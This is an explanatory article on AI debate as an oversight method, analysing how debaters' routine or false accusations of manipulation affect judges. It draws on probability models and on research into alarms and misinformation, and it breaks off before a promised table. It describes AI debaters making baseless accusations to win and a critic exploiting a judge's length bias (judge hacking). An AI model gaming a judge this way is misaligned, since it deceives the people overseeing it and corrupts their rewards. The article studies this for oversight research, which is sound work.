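# Cry-wolf effects when AI debaters accuse each other of manipulation

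## AI debate, accusations of manipulation, and how a judge can respond

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. The verdict can then serve as a training reward, so the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. Supporters hope that honest arguments will win, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors and tricks.

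A debater can warn the judge that the opponent is manipulating them. A true warning is valuable, but both debaters can easily make this accusation in every debate, and a judge who hears it every time may stop listening to it. Researchers who study alarms call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after many have proved false. The judge might also start to distrust everything either side says, or return to an earlier opinion. Alternatively, the accusations may remain valuable, because a judge can check some of them.

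### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the debate method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so any increase in one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. A single model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched.

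In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, because the debaters bring up whatever matters. The judge only has to decide the last point on which they still disagree.

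The hope for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they show how it could hold in theory. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but can test whether any one number is prime. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one half is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half, Bob points again, and they continue down to a single number, which the judge tests. Each time Bob points to a half, he is in effect accusing Alice of lying about it. If she has told the truth throughout, his accusations lead to a number she was right about, and he loses.

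Arguments in ordinary language have no such procedure, and on manipulation Irving and colleagues rely more on the judge. They suggest telling the judge to punish behaviour that the other player shows to be misleading, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. They also consider a "mind hack", in which a capable AI uses text alone to talk a person into something dangerous. If Alice tries this, they write, "Bob can win by pointing out the malicious attempt". They want statements short enough that a hack would need many of them. They reject rewarding both agents for acting honestly, because the two could collude on a consistent set of lies and debate needs an adversary who points out flaws.

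The passage on mind hacks does not cover the case in which Bob reports an attempt that Alice never made. That case is hard to dismiss because the reward is zero-sum, so anything that lowers the judge's trust in Alice raises Bob's chance of winning, whether or not it is true. Irving and colleagues observe that a debater who expects to lose benefits from making the outcome more random, and that lying may be one way to do this. A baseless accusation seems to be another way.

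A judge's habits matter more in training than in a single debate. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched an argument for the safety of a system trained through debate. They expect the judge's random errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. Habitually believing or habitually dismissing accusations of manipulation would be a systematic error.

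### Debate formats

In two-answer debate, one of several versions that experimenters have used, each debater defends a different answer and the judge chooses between them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this version with people in every role. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a short story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. Judges found the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an answer with no opponent. The expert's answer was wrong in half of the consultancies.

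Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced human judges with language models and again found that debate outperformed consultancy. They caution that consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant is randomly assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time. To measure how much each format amplifies the stronger model's existing mistakes, they also tested open versions, in which the consultant or one of the two debaters argues for the answer it would have chosen itself.

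In proposer-critic debate, one AI proposes an answer, another criticises it without having to defend an answer of its own, and the judge rules on the proposed answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with the proposer as well as disagree. But where a critic's reward rises as the judge's approval of the answer falls, the critic can win just by discrediting the proposer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward in training, and without a word limit the critic soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

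### General and specific accusations

An accusation of manipulation is a debater's statement to the judge that the opponent is misleading or manipulating. It is a claim about the opponent, such as "my opponent trimmed that figure to fool you", rather than about the question being debated, such as "that figure is wrong". In practice the two overlap, because showing that a statement is false often implies that someone meant to deceive.

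Suppose two AI debaters argue over whether a new bus lane has shortened journeys in a city. Alice says it has, and quotes a transport report: "average journeys fell by five minutes". Bob tells the judge that Alice is using rhetoric to steer the judge towards a comfortable conclusion. Alice replies that Bob is attacking her because he has no case, and that this is itself manipulative. Neither accusation names a passage that the judge could check, and both debaters could have used the same words whatever the report contained.

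Now suppose Bob says instead that Alice ended her quotation early, and that the sentence continues "during the school holidays". Alice answers that Bob has left out the table on the next page, which shows the same fall in October. Each accusation concerns a specific quotation or omission, so a judge with the report can check both in a minute. Both may be accurate, in which case Alice's quotation was misleading but Bob is still wrong about the bus lane.

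Whether an accusation is specific or general does not settle whether it is true. Some debaters may mislead through tone, or through a slant spread so evenly over a speech that no single sentence reveals it. Whether the judge can check an accusation also depends on what the judge can see. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge could not open the story, so the judge could check a complaint about missing context only if the accuser quoted that context.

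That experiment also gives a first indication of how much such accusations can influence judges. Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish every exposed lie, because honest debaters make mistakes and it is often hard to tell whether someone has lied. Judges still usually decided firmly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Some of their verdicts were wrong because the dishonest debater had persuaded them that the honest one was lying.

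### Four responses

A judge who has heard accusations from both sides can ignore them and decide based on the rest of the debate. The judge loses no useful information by ignoring the general accusations about the bus lane, but ignoring the specific ones means missing the trimmed quotation and, with it, the October table.

The judge can instead conclude that both debaters are manipulators and believe less of what either says. This blanket distrust lowers the judge's belief in true and false claims alike. The judge now doubts the October table too, though nobody has found anything wrong with it.

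The judge can also decide by what they believed before the debate. Alice then beats Bob if the judge always liked bus lanes, and loses if the judge always hated them. Irving and colleagues listed a similar danger among their reasons to worry about debate: belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion instead of by its logic. They did not connect it with accusations.

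A judge can also check the accusations and use the result, for example by opening the report, reading the rest of a quoted sentence or looking at the table. AI judges differ in how readily they do this. Elasky and colleagues distinguish judges who treat a critic's words as claims to verify from judges who treat them as testimony to summarise. Debate improved on consultancy in three of their five debater-judge pairings. In those three, the judges verified the critic's claims, but the critic was also better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so checking alone may not explain the gain.

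A single judge can combine these responses, for example by ignoring general accusations and checking specific ones. Researchers can't distinguish the responses in an experiment only by counting how often the judge believes what a debater says.

### Discernment and response bias

When people believe less after a warning, they may have become better at spotting falsehoods, or they may have become harder to convince of anything. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Discernment, which the theory calls sensitivity, is how well a judge tells true claims from false ones. Response bias is how readily the judge believes or disbelieves claims, whether or not they are true.

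Sensitivity and response bias are both calculated from H, the share of true claims that the judge believes (hits), and F, the share of false claims that the judge believes (false alarms). The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is z(H) − z(F). Response bias, written c, is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. The judge leans towards "true" when c is negative and towards "false" when it is positive. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the same convention.

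Suppose a judge believes 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After a round of mutual accusations, those figures drop to 60% and 30%. The judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by d′, is unchanged at about 0.78 (0.524 + 0.253 before, 0.253 + 0.524 after). Belief in false claims fell by a quarter only because response bias changed, making the judge less willing to believe any claim. The table compares this invented case with two others in which belief in true claims falls by the same amount.

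| Case | True claims believed | False claims believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accusations | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After: blanket distrust | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | +0.14 |
| After: better discernment | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| After: worse discernment | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Blanket distrust can lower a judge's accuracy even when d′ stays the same. If half of all claims are true, the judge gets 65% of them right both before and after becoming distrustful. If four in five are true, accuracy falls from 68% to 62%. If most are false, accuracy rises.

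*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) adds a third measure, myside bias, which is a lower threshold (c) for accepting claims that suit one's own views than for accepting claims that do not. The judge's four possible responses to accusations should therefore affect the measures differently. Ignoring accusations changes none of them, and blanket distrust raises c for all claims. Falling back on prior belief widens the gap in c between claims that suit the judge's views and claims that do not. Successful checking raises d′.

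### Evidence from headlines and alarms

Most of the evidence on how people react to warnings comes from outside AI debate, and much of it concerns news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants, who typically each rated the accuracy of about twenty true and false headlines. On average, people told the two apart well, but they more often doubted true headlines than believed false ones. Studies of warnings use similar ratings. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, for example, a general banner about source reputation lowered people's trust in accurate results.

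The rest of the evidence comes largely from alarms in workplaces and vehicles. Designers set alarm thresholds low so that they miss few dangerous events, but this causes false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how operators then trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. The size of the effect is less certain. The driving studies reviewed in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* have mixed results, and in some of them drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates.

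These findings should be applied to debate with care because a debater, unlike a smoke detector, gains from being believed. A smoke detector's false alarms come from a cautious setting that someone can adjust, whereas a debater's false accusations come from the reward itself. A sensible judge therefore has grounds to discount a debater's accusations even before any have proved false.

Unlike a headline, an accused debater can also answer, so the judge may see a false accusation refuted. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. If this also holds for accusations, an honest debater must use limited space to answer them, because leaving one unanswered is risky.

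Finally, a debate judge has to choose, whereas someone rating headlines can mark them all false. In a two-answer debate, a judge who trusts neither side must still name a winner, so doubting both equally may not change who wins. In a proposer-critic debate, the judge rules on only one answer, and general doubt could count against either that answer or the criticism of it.

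## The view that routine accusations stop carrying information

If Bob would have called Alice manipulative no matter what she did, his accusation gives the judge no reason to think she manipulated anyone. An accusation is evidence only if debaters make it more often when it is true than when it is false.

The case for ignoring routine accusations rests on two claims: judges should discount them because they carry little information, and people who hear many false warnings learn to discount them. Simple probability strongly supports the first claim, at least for general accusations. The evidence for the second is more mixed, and much of it comes from settings where people found out afterwards whether each warning was right.

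### Why debaters would accuse every time

A general accusation takes up only a sentence of a debater's limited space, and the judge can hardly prove it false, so the accuser risks very little unless the designers add a penalty. If accusing wins even slightly more often than keeping quiet, training will spread the habit, without any planning by the debater, to debates in which the opponent has done nothing wrong.

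Silence can also hurt a debater. If Alice accuses Bob and he does not accuse her back, the judge may conclude that he looked for tricks in her speech and found none. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that people draw a similar conclusion about news headlines that carry no warning when other headlines do. In their first study, 5,271 people each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some saw no warnings, and others saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But it also raised the average rating of false headlines without the label to 0.229, and of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. Both effects were small, though the unintended rise was about a third as large as the intended fall.

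Pennycook and colleagues explain the rise with a model in which readers follow Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. A reader starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it (c), and how often they make mistakes (e). Fact-checkers then label a true headline with probability ce and a false one with probability c(1 − e). If they are right more often than wrong, a true headline is therefore more likely than a false one to go unlabelled, by a factor of (1 − ce) / (1 − c(1 − e)). If c is 0.5 and e is 0.1, the factor is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. A reader who was undecided about a headline should then give it a 63% chance of being true after seeing that it has no label.

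This inference works only because the reader can't tell whether anyone has checked the headline. If fact-checkers also label the headlines they find to be true, a missing label means nobody checked, and the factor becomes 1. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in a second study that asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. With no labels anywhere, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, that rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones. It fell to 26.9% when some true headlines also had a "TRUE" stamp.

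In a debate, an accusation takes the place of the label, so a debater who says nothing about the opponent's quotations will seem to vouch for them, even if there was no time to check them. The judge's inference should be stronger than a headline reader's, because a debater, unlike a neutral fact-checker, wants to find fault. Debaters could prevent it by telling the judge which passages they had checked and found accurate, but in a zero-sum game they gain nothing by confirming the opponent's quotations.

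### How much an accusation tells the judge

A simple model, built here for illustration and not taken from published work, quantifies the loss of information. Each debater accuses a manipulative opponent with probability r and an honest opponent with probability f, independently of what the other debater does. The judge knows both rates and that exactly one debater is manipulating.

Suppose that Bob accuses Alice and she does not accuse him. If Alice is the manipulator, then Bob has accused a manipulative opponent (probability r) and Alice has refrained from accusing an honest one (1 − f). If Bob is the manipulator, he has accused an honest opponent (f) and Alice has refrained from accusing a manipulative one (1 − r). Dividing the first case by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this evidence is if Alice is the manipulator than if Bob is:

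r(1 − f) / [f(1 − r)]

If debaters accuse selectively, with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the ratio is 0.72/0.02, or 36 to 1 in the accuser's favour. A judge who began undecided should be 97% sure that Alice is the manipulator. If debaters accuse routinely, with r = 0.95 and f = 0.9, the ratio is 0.095/0.045, or about 2 to 1, and the judge should be only 68% sure.

| | Selective accusers (r = 0.8, f = 0.1) | Routine accusers (r = 0.95, f = 0.9) |
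|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a lone accusation | 36 | 2.1 |
| Debates with a lone accusation | 74% | 14% |
| Debates with mutual accusation | 8% | 85.5% |
| Judge's accuracy from accusations alone | 85% | 52.5% |

The last row assumes that the judge sides with the accuser when only one debater makes an accusation, and otherwise tosses a coin. Such a judge identifies the manipulator with probability ½ + (r − f)/2, which depends only on the gap between the two rates.

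The ratio for a lone accusation is the product of two ratios: r/f, which comes from Bob's accusation, and (1 − f)/(1 − r), which comes from Alice's silence. For selective accusers these are 8 and 4.5. For routine accusers they are 1.06 and 2, so Bob's accusation adds almost no information and most of what remains comes from Alice's silence. Accusing therefore barely helps routine accusers, but a debater who stops will look guilty by comparison.

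If each debater accuses a manipulative opponent with probability r and an honest one with probability f, and only one debater is manipulating, both will accuse with probability r × f whichever one it is. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, even when debaters accuse selectively, so the two accusations cannot help the judge decide who is manipulating.

If a judge allows for the possibility that both debaters are manipulating, mutual accusations make it more likely that they are. Suppose each debater manipulates in 30% of debates, independently of the other, so that both do so in 9%. If selective accusers accuse each other, the probability that both are manipulating rises to 60%. If routine accusers do, it rises to just under 10%. Mutual accusations can therefore give a judge good reason to suspect both sides, but only when debaters usually refrain from accusing each other. Whether the judge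 should also doubt their true statements is a separate question.

The model also shows why selective accusing is unlikely to last. Suppose the judge still sides with a lone accuser and otherwise tosses a coin, and Bob is manipulating an honest Alice who accuses manipulators 80% of the time. If Bob never accuses her, he wins only when Alice also stays silent and he wins the toss, which happens 10% of the time. If he always accuses her, he wins 60% of the time. Irving and colleagues remark that a losing debater benefits from randomness, and Bob's false accusation gives him a coin toss in every debate he would otherwise lose because Alice accused him. Alice also has a reason to accuse every time, because against an opponent who always accuses, she loses whenever she stays silent. Both therefore end up always accusing, and the judge decides every debate by coin toss.

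### Where the model fails

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the two accusations are interchangeable, and a general accusation is not interchangeable with a specific one. Suppose debaters accuse 50% of manipulators and 2% of honest opponents of trimming a quotation, but complain about rhetoric at the routine rates of 95% and 90%. If Bob makes the quotation complaint and Alice answers with the rhetoric one, the ratio is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.95), or about 24 to 1 in Bob's favour. A judge who noted only that both sides had made accusations would lose this information.

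The debaters may also differ in how readily they accuse. If the judge knows that Bob rarely accuses honest opponents and that Alice accuses everyone, Bob's accusation should count for more. Irving and colleagues suggest having one model play both sides, which makes such differences less likely, but the model could still behave differently when it argues for a false answer.

Accusations are also not always independent. If Alice accuses Bob only because he accused her, the judge learns nothing from her accusation and should weigh only his. Suppose Bob speaks first and accuses at the selective rates, and Alice always retaliates. The ratio is then r/f, or 8 to 1 in Bob's favour, even though both debaters made accusations. But once debaters learn that judges reward the first accuser, they will rush to accuse first, and the order will also lose its value as evidence.

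### Costless messages and babbling

Economics has a more general result. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message that the receiver can't verify, and sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. One possible outcome is that the receiver ignores every message. The sender then has no reason to make the messages depend on the truth, so the receiver is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

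Babbling is always possible, but when the two sides want similar things, the sender can also convey some information. In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to match it, and the sender wants the receiver to overshoot by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the sender can credibly tell the receiver whether the number is above or below 0.3, but nothing more precise. If it is 0.25 or more, only babbling is possible.

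A debater's interests differ from the judge's, because Bob wants the judge to distrust his opponent, Alice, whether or not she is manipulating. If one wording reliably made the judge more suspicious than another, Bob would use it in every debate, and the judge would soon be unable to use it to tell manipulators from anyone else.

This argument applies much better to general accusations than to specific ones, because the theory assumes that the receiver cannot verify anything. It also assumes that the sender cares only about the outcome. A model with some trained reluctance to lie might accuse honest opponents less often than manipulative ones, which would keep r above f. But debate training would weaken that reluctance wherever false accusations won debates.

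### Laboratory studies of false alarms

Psychologists have long studied whether people discount unreliable warnings. Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms is a standard reference for the idea that too many unfounded warnings make people complacent. Later experiments measured how much less people respond to unreliable warnings.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching, so they answered about a quarter of the alarms in the least reliable condition. The rest took an all-or-none approach. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation that appears to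 describe the same experiment, also found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed response rates.

These students discounted the alarms in proportion to their unreliability rather than ignoring them altogether. This is inefficient when all the alarms look alike. If 75% of alarms are true, and answering a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge who believed some general accusations and dismissed others, with no way to tell them apart, would have the same problem.

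LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied advice about icy roads. The details here come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which appears to cover the same experiment and analyses data from 354 students. On each of 60 simulated nights, students decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students received a computer's advice. LeClerc varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before the computer recommended salt, which changed the share of its salting recommendations that were false alarms.

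| Chance of freezing needed for a recommendation | Nights with a recommendation to salt | False alarms among them | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students who saw the advice made decisions that matched it no more often than students who never saw it. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance was low both when false alarms were most common and when they were rarest. LeClerc suspects that missed freezes hurt students at the 40% threshold, because misses become more common when a system warns less.

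The 10% threshold most closely resembles routine accusation. The computer recommended salt on all 18 nights that froze, but also on 38 of the 42 that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Students acted in line with this advice only slightly more than if they had never seen it, as the discounting view predicts. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, where almost 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, students followed the computer for an average of three trials before they stopped.

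The overall effect was still modest. LeClerc and Joslyn described false alarms as possibly a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings, according to a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The experiment tested only false-alarm rates between 53% and 68%, so it didn't measure how people respond to warnings that are nearly always right. Stating the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Including it at the 20% threshold raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20, whereas moving the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference.

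Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, also found that probabilities helped. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens, and saw the outcome after each round. Some received only a recommendation, while others saw the probability of a loss. The two groups differed most when the forecast called for a different choice from the one that was best without a forecast. In those rounds, students who saw probabilities made the recommended choice 88% or 94% of the time, depending on the cost, compared with 62% or 68% for the others.

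False alarms reduced compliance with these calls for a change, but not with forecasts that supported the default. Bolton and Katok's regression implies that, at a given point in the game, each earlier false alarm lowered the odds of compliance by roughly 9% for students who saw only recommendations and 5% for the others. They suggest that a recommendation without a probability loses more credibility because it hides the uncertainty. Explaining to students how the recommendation was calculated did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

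By the same reasoning, "Alice probably cut this quotation short" might remain more credible after a few mistakes than "Alice is manipulating you". But the probabilities in these experiments were accurate, and a debater can exaggerate a probability as easily as an accusation.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this makes people less likely to take shelter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. But casualty figures do not show what people did when they heard the warning.

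For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of a severe weather event. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The estimate implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting. Yet the residents seemed unaware of the ratio. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms on a ten-point scale, 65% chose 1 or 2, although most areas had ratios above 50%, and in the regression the actual ratio did not predict residents' perception of it. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the link with behaviour, which is hard to explain as learned distrust if people don't know how often the warnings are wrong.

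Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. Respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, while the average in their counties was about 87%. The actual ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 44% also agreed that they would be more critical of those warnings. These answers concern hypothetical behaviour. About 30% of respondents also lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm, and this limited variation would make an effect harder to detect.

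Even if people keep responding to tornado warnings, judges should not necessarily respond to routine accusations. Tornadoes are so rare that a warning with a one-in-four chance of being right greatly raises the probability of one. Suppose that 30% of debaters manipulate and all debaters accuse at the routine rates in the model. About 31% of accusations are then true, a higher share than for tornado warnings, but an accusation tells the judge almost nothing, because the probability of manipulation was already 30%. The share of accusations that prove false is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge should discount them, unless the judge also knows how common manipulation is.

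### Warnings from distrusted sources

Cameron Martel and David Rand's 2024 research on fact-checking labels suggests that warnings can influence even people who distrust their source. As Reynolds (2024) reports in *Fact checks work*, they pooled 21 studies with 14,133 participants, who rated their trust in fact-checkers and then saw headlines with or without warning labels. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, by about 20% among the least trusting quarter of participants, and by 12.9% among those with no trust in fact-checkers.

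*Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), an account from the researchers' university, gives several possible explanations. The labels may have prompted people to examine the headlines more critically, or people may have worried that endorsing something labelled false would hurt their reputation. Some Republicans may also express distrust of fact-checkers because political cues encourage it, without deeply holding that view.

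If judges behave the same way, a judge who claims to ignore accusations may still be influenced by them. This would be harmful where accusations carry no information, because any change in the judge's belief would be unjustified. It would also give debaters a reason to keep accusing each other, even in front of a judge who distrusts them both. But the comparison with debate is loose. The fact-checkers did not gain by discrediting a headline, the labels appeared on headlines that were false, and the participants who distrusted fact-checkers had not just watched them make a long series of false claims.

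### Memory and feedback

To learn from false alarms, people have to remember earlier warnings and find out which were wrong. The students in LeClerc's study and the players in Bolton and Katok's saw the outcome of every round. But Trainor and colleagues point out that no official or informal system tells the public when a tornado warning was a false alarm, which may be why residents' guesses were so far from the record.

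The judge of a single debate has even less to learn from, because there are no earlier debates to remember and the judge may never find out whether an accusation was true. An AI judge that has no memory of earlier debates is in the same position, unless its developers train it on past results or include them in its instructions. Such a judge can still discount accusations after considering why debaters make them or seeing a debater refute several in the same debate. But this differs from the gradual loss of trust that alarm researchers measured.

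Even a person who judges hundreds of debates may not get feedback on whether the accusations were accurate. Learning the correct answer to the debate question does not reveal this, since Alice may have trimmed her quotation and still be right about the bus lane. A judge who treats losing as proof of manipulation would misjudge which accusations were accurate.

Developers can measure the problem better than judges can, because they can count accusations across thousands of debates. Suppose debaters accuse their opponents 99% of the time and manipulate in 30% of debates. Then they must accuse honest opponents at least 98.6% of the time, so an accusation can be at most about 1.4% more likely against a manipulator than against an honest debater. A very high accusation rate therefore shows that an accusation carries little information by itself. A moderate rate does not show that accusations are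 informative, because debaters might be accusing at random. To estimate the accusation rates against manipulators and honest debaters separately, developers would need debates in which they already knew who was manipulating, for example because they had told one side to do so.

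## The view that accusations make judges doubt true claims as well as false ones

A judge may still react to an accusation that carries almost no information. On this view, Alice's and Bob's accusations make the judge distrust claims in general, including those that nobody has shown to be wrong.

Researchers have tested whether warnings about misinformation make news readers doubt true claims as well as false ones. Most of the experiments found some loss of belief in true information, though it was usually small. The loss appeared mainly after warnings about misinformation in general and after a false warning about a whole article. In one large experiment, labels on particular false headlines did not reduce belief in true information.

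### When it is reasonable to doubt a speaker

Some loss of belief in true claims is reasonable. A judge who can't check Alice's figures has to rely on her honesty, so good evidence that she is manipulative is also a reason to doubt the figures.

A small model, again with invented numbers, shows by how much. Suppose that 30% of debaters manipulate, that honest debaters' claims are true 95% of the time, and that manipulative debaters' claims are true 70% of the time, because even a misleading case contains many accurate statements. Before any accusation, the judge should give one of Alice's claims an 87.5% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7).

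Bob then accuses her. At the selective rates used earlier (80% of manipulators and 10% of honest opponents), the probability that Alice is manipulative rises from 30% to 77%, and the chance that her claim is true falls from 87% to 76%. At the routine rates (95% and 90%), the probability that she is manipulative rises only to 31%, and the chance that her claim is true stays at 87%.

So a judge should believe Alice's claims less after a selective accusation, even though most of them are still true, but it would be a mistake to doubt them as much after a routine one. Experiments need to establish whether people lose belief in true claims when a warning gives them little or no reason to.

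### General warnings and labels on single headlines

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared two kinds of warning in an experiment with 2,994 Americans recruited online in May 2017. Most participants saw nine political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, six false and three true, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4.

Some participants first read a general warning with tips for recognising false news, similar to a message Facebook had shown its users. It lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true headlines by 0.12. These drops did not differ significantly, so the warning made people slightly more doubtful of both kinds of headline without detectably changing how well they told the two apart.

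Other participants saw tags on four of the six false headlines. A "Disputed" tag lowered the rating of a false headline by 0.24 points, and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34. Without a tag or a general warning, people considered a false headline at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time. That fell to 19% with a "Disputed" tag and 16% with a "Rated false" tag. The true headlines had no tags, and their ratings did not fall. They rose by an estimated 0.06 and 0.03 points, which could easily be chance.

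The general warning lowered belief in true headlines, but the tags on particular false headlines did not, so these results do not show that all warnings make people doubt the truth.

A third group received both the general warning and the tags, and their ratings of true headlines did not fall either. Summing the regression estimates gives a change of +0.03 points for the warning with "Disputed" tags and +0.05 with "Rated false" tags, compared with −0.12 for the warning alone. Perhaps people directed their suspicion at the tagged headlines, so untagged ones seemed safe. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this pattern, and it was statistically significant only for the "Rated false" tags, so it needs replication. If it also holds for debates, a general accusation may do less damage to true claims when a specific accusation accompanies it.

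The tags resemble specific accusations because each pointed to one item. But the tags named two fact-checking organisations as their source, and every tag in this experiment was correct, whereas a debater can attach an equally specific accusation to a true claim.

### Warnings followed only by true headlines

Two-thirds of the headlines in that experiment were false. Participants who had just read a warning about false news may have noticed how many headlines were false and reasonably become more doubtful of the rest. The unwarned participants saw the same mix of true and false headlines, so the mix alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, but it may have made the warning more convincing.

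*Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) describes an experiment without this problem, because participants rated only true headlines. The researchers recruited 1,305 Americans in January 2022. Each participant read one of five texts and then rated the credibility of four headlines from 0 to 100:

- a warning that misinformation was widespread
- a false article
- the same false article, followed by a fact-check
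- a message explaining that people see relatively little misinformation and need not lose trust in all news
- for the control group, an article about the restoration of a painting

People who had read the warning and people who had read only the false article rated the true headlines as less credible than the control group did. When a fact-check followed the false article, ratings did not differ significantly from the control group's. People who had read the reassuring message gave higher ratings than those who had read the warning, but not higher than the control group.

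The researchers interpret this through truth-default theory, the communication scholar Timothy Levine's account of how people judge honesty. People normally presume that others are telling the truth, and consider deception only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistency or information from a third party. On this account, a warning about misinformation can make people suspicious of whatever comes next. An opponent's accusation would do so more directly, because it supplies both information from a third party and a motive to lie.

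Participants did not rate any false headlines, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning also protected them from falsehoods, which is the other half of discernment. It does show that a warning can reduce belief in true information when no false headlines appear alongside it.

### Messages tested in three countries

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of messages on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants outside the control group saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Everyone rated three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

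The posts contained fact-checks, tips for evaluating news, or news coverage of misinformation, and each type came in two versions. The fact-checks emphasised either who had made a false claim or the claim itself. The tips concerned either misinformation or bias. Both versions of the news coverage presented misinformation as a threat, but one added that its reach is limited.

The table shows how much each message changed average belief compared with the control group. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

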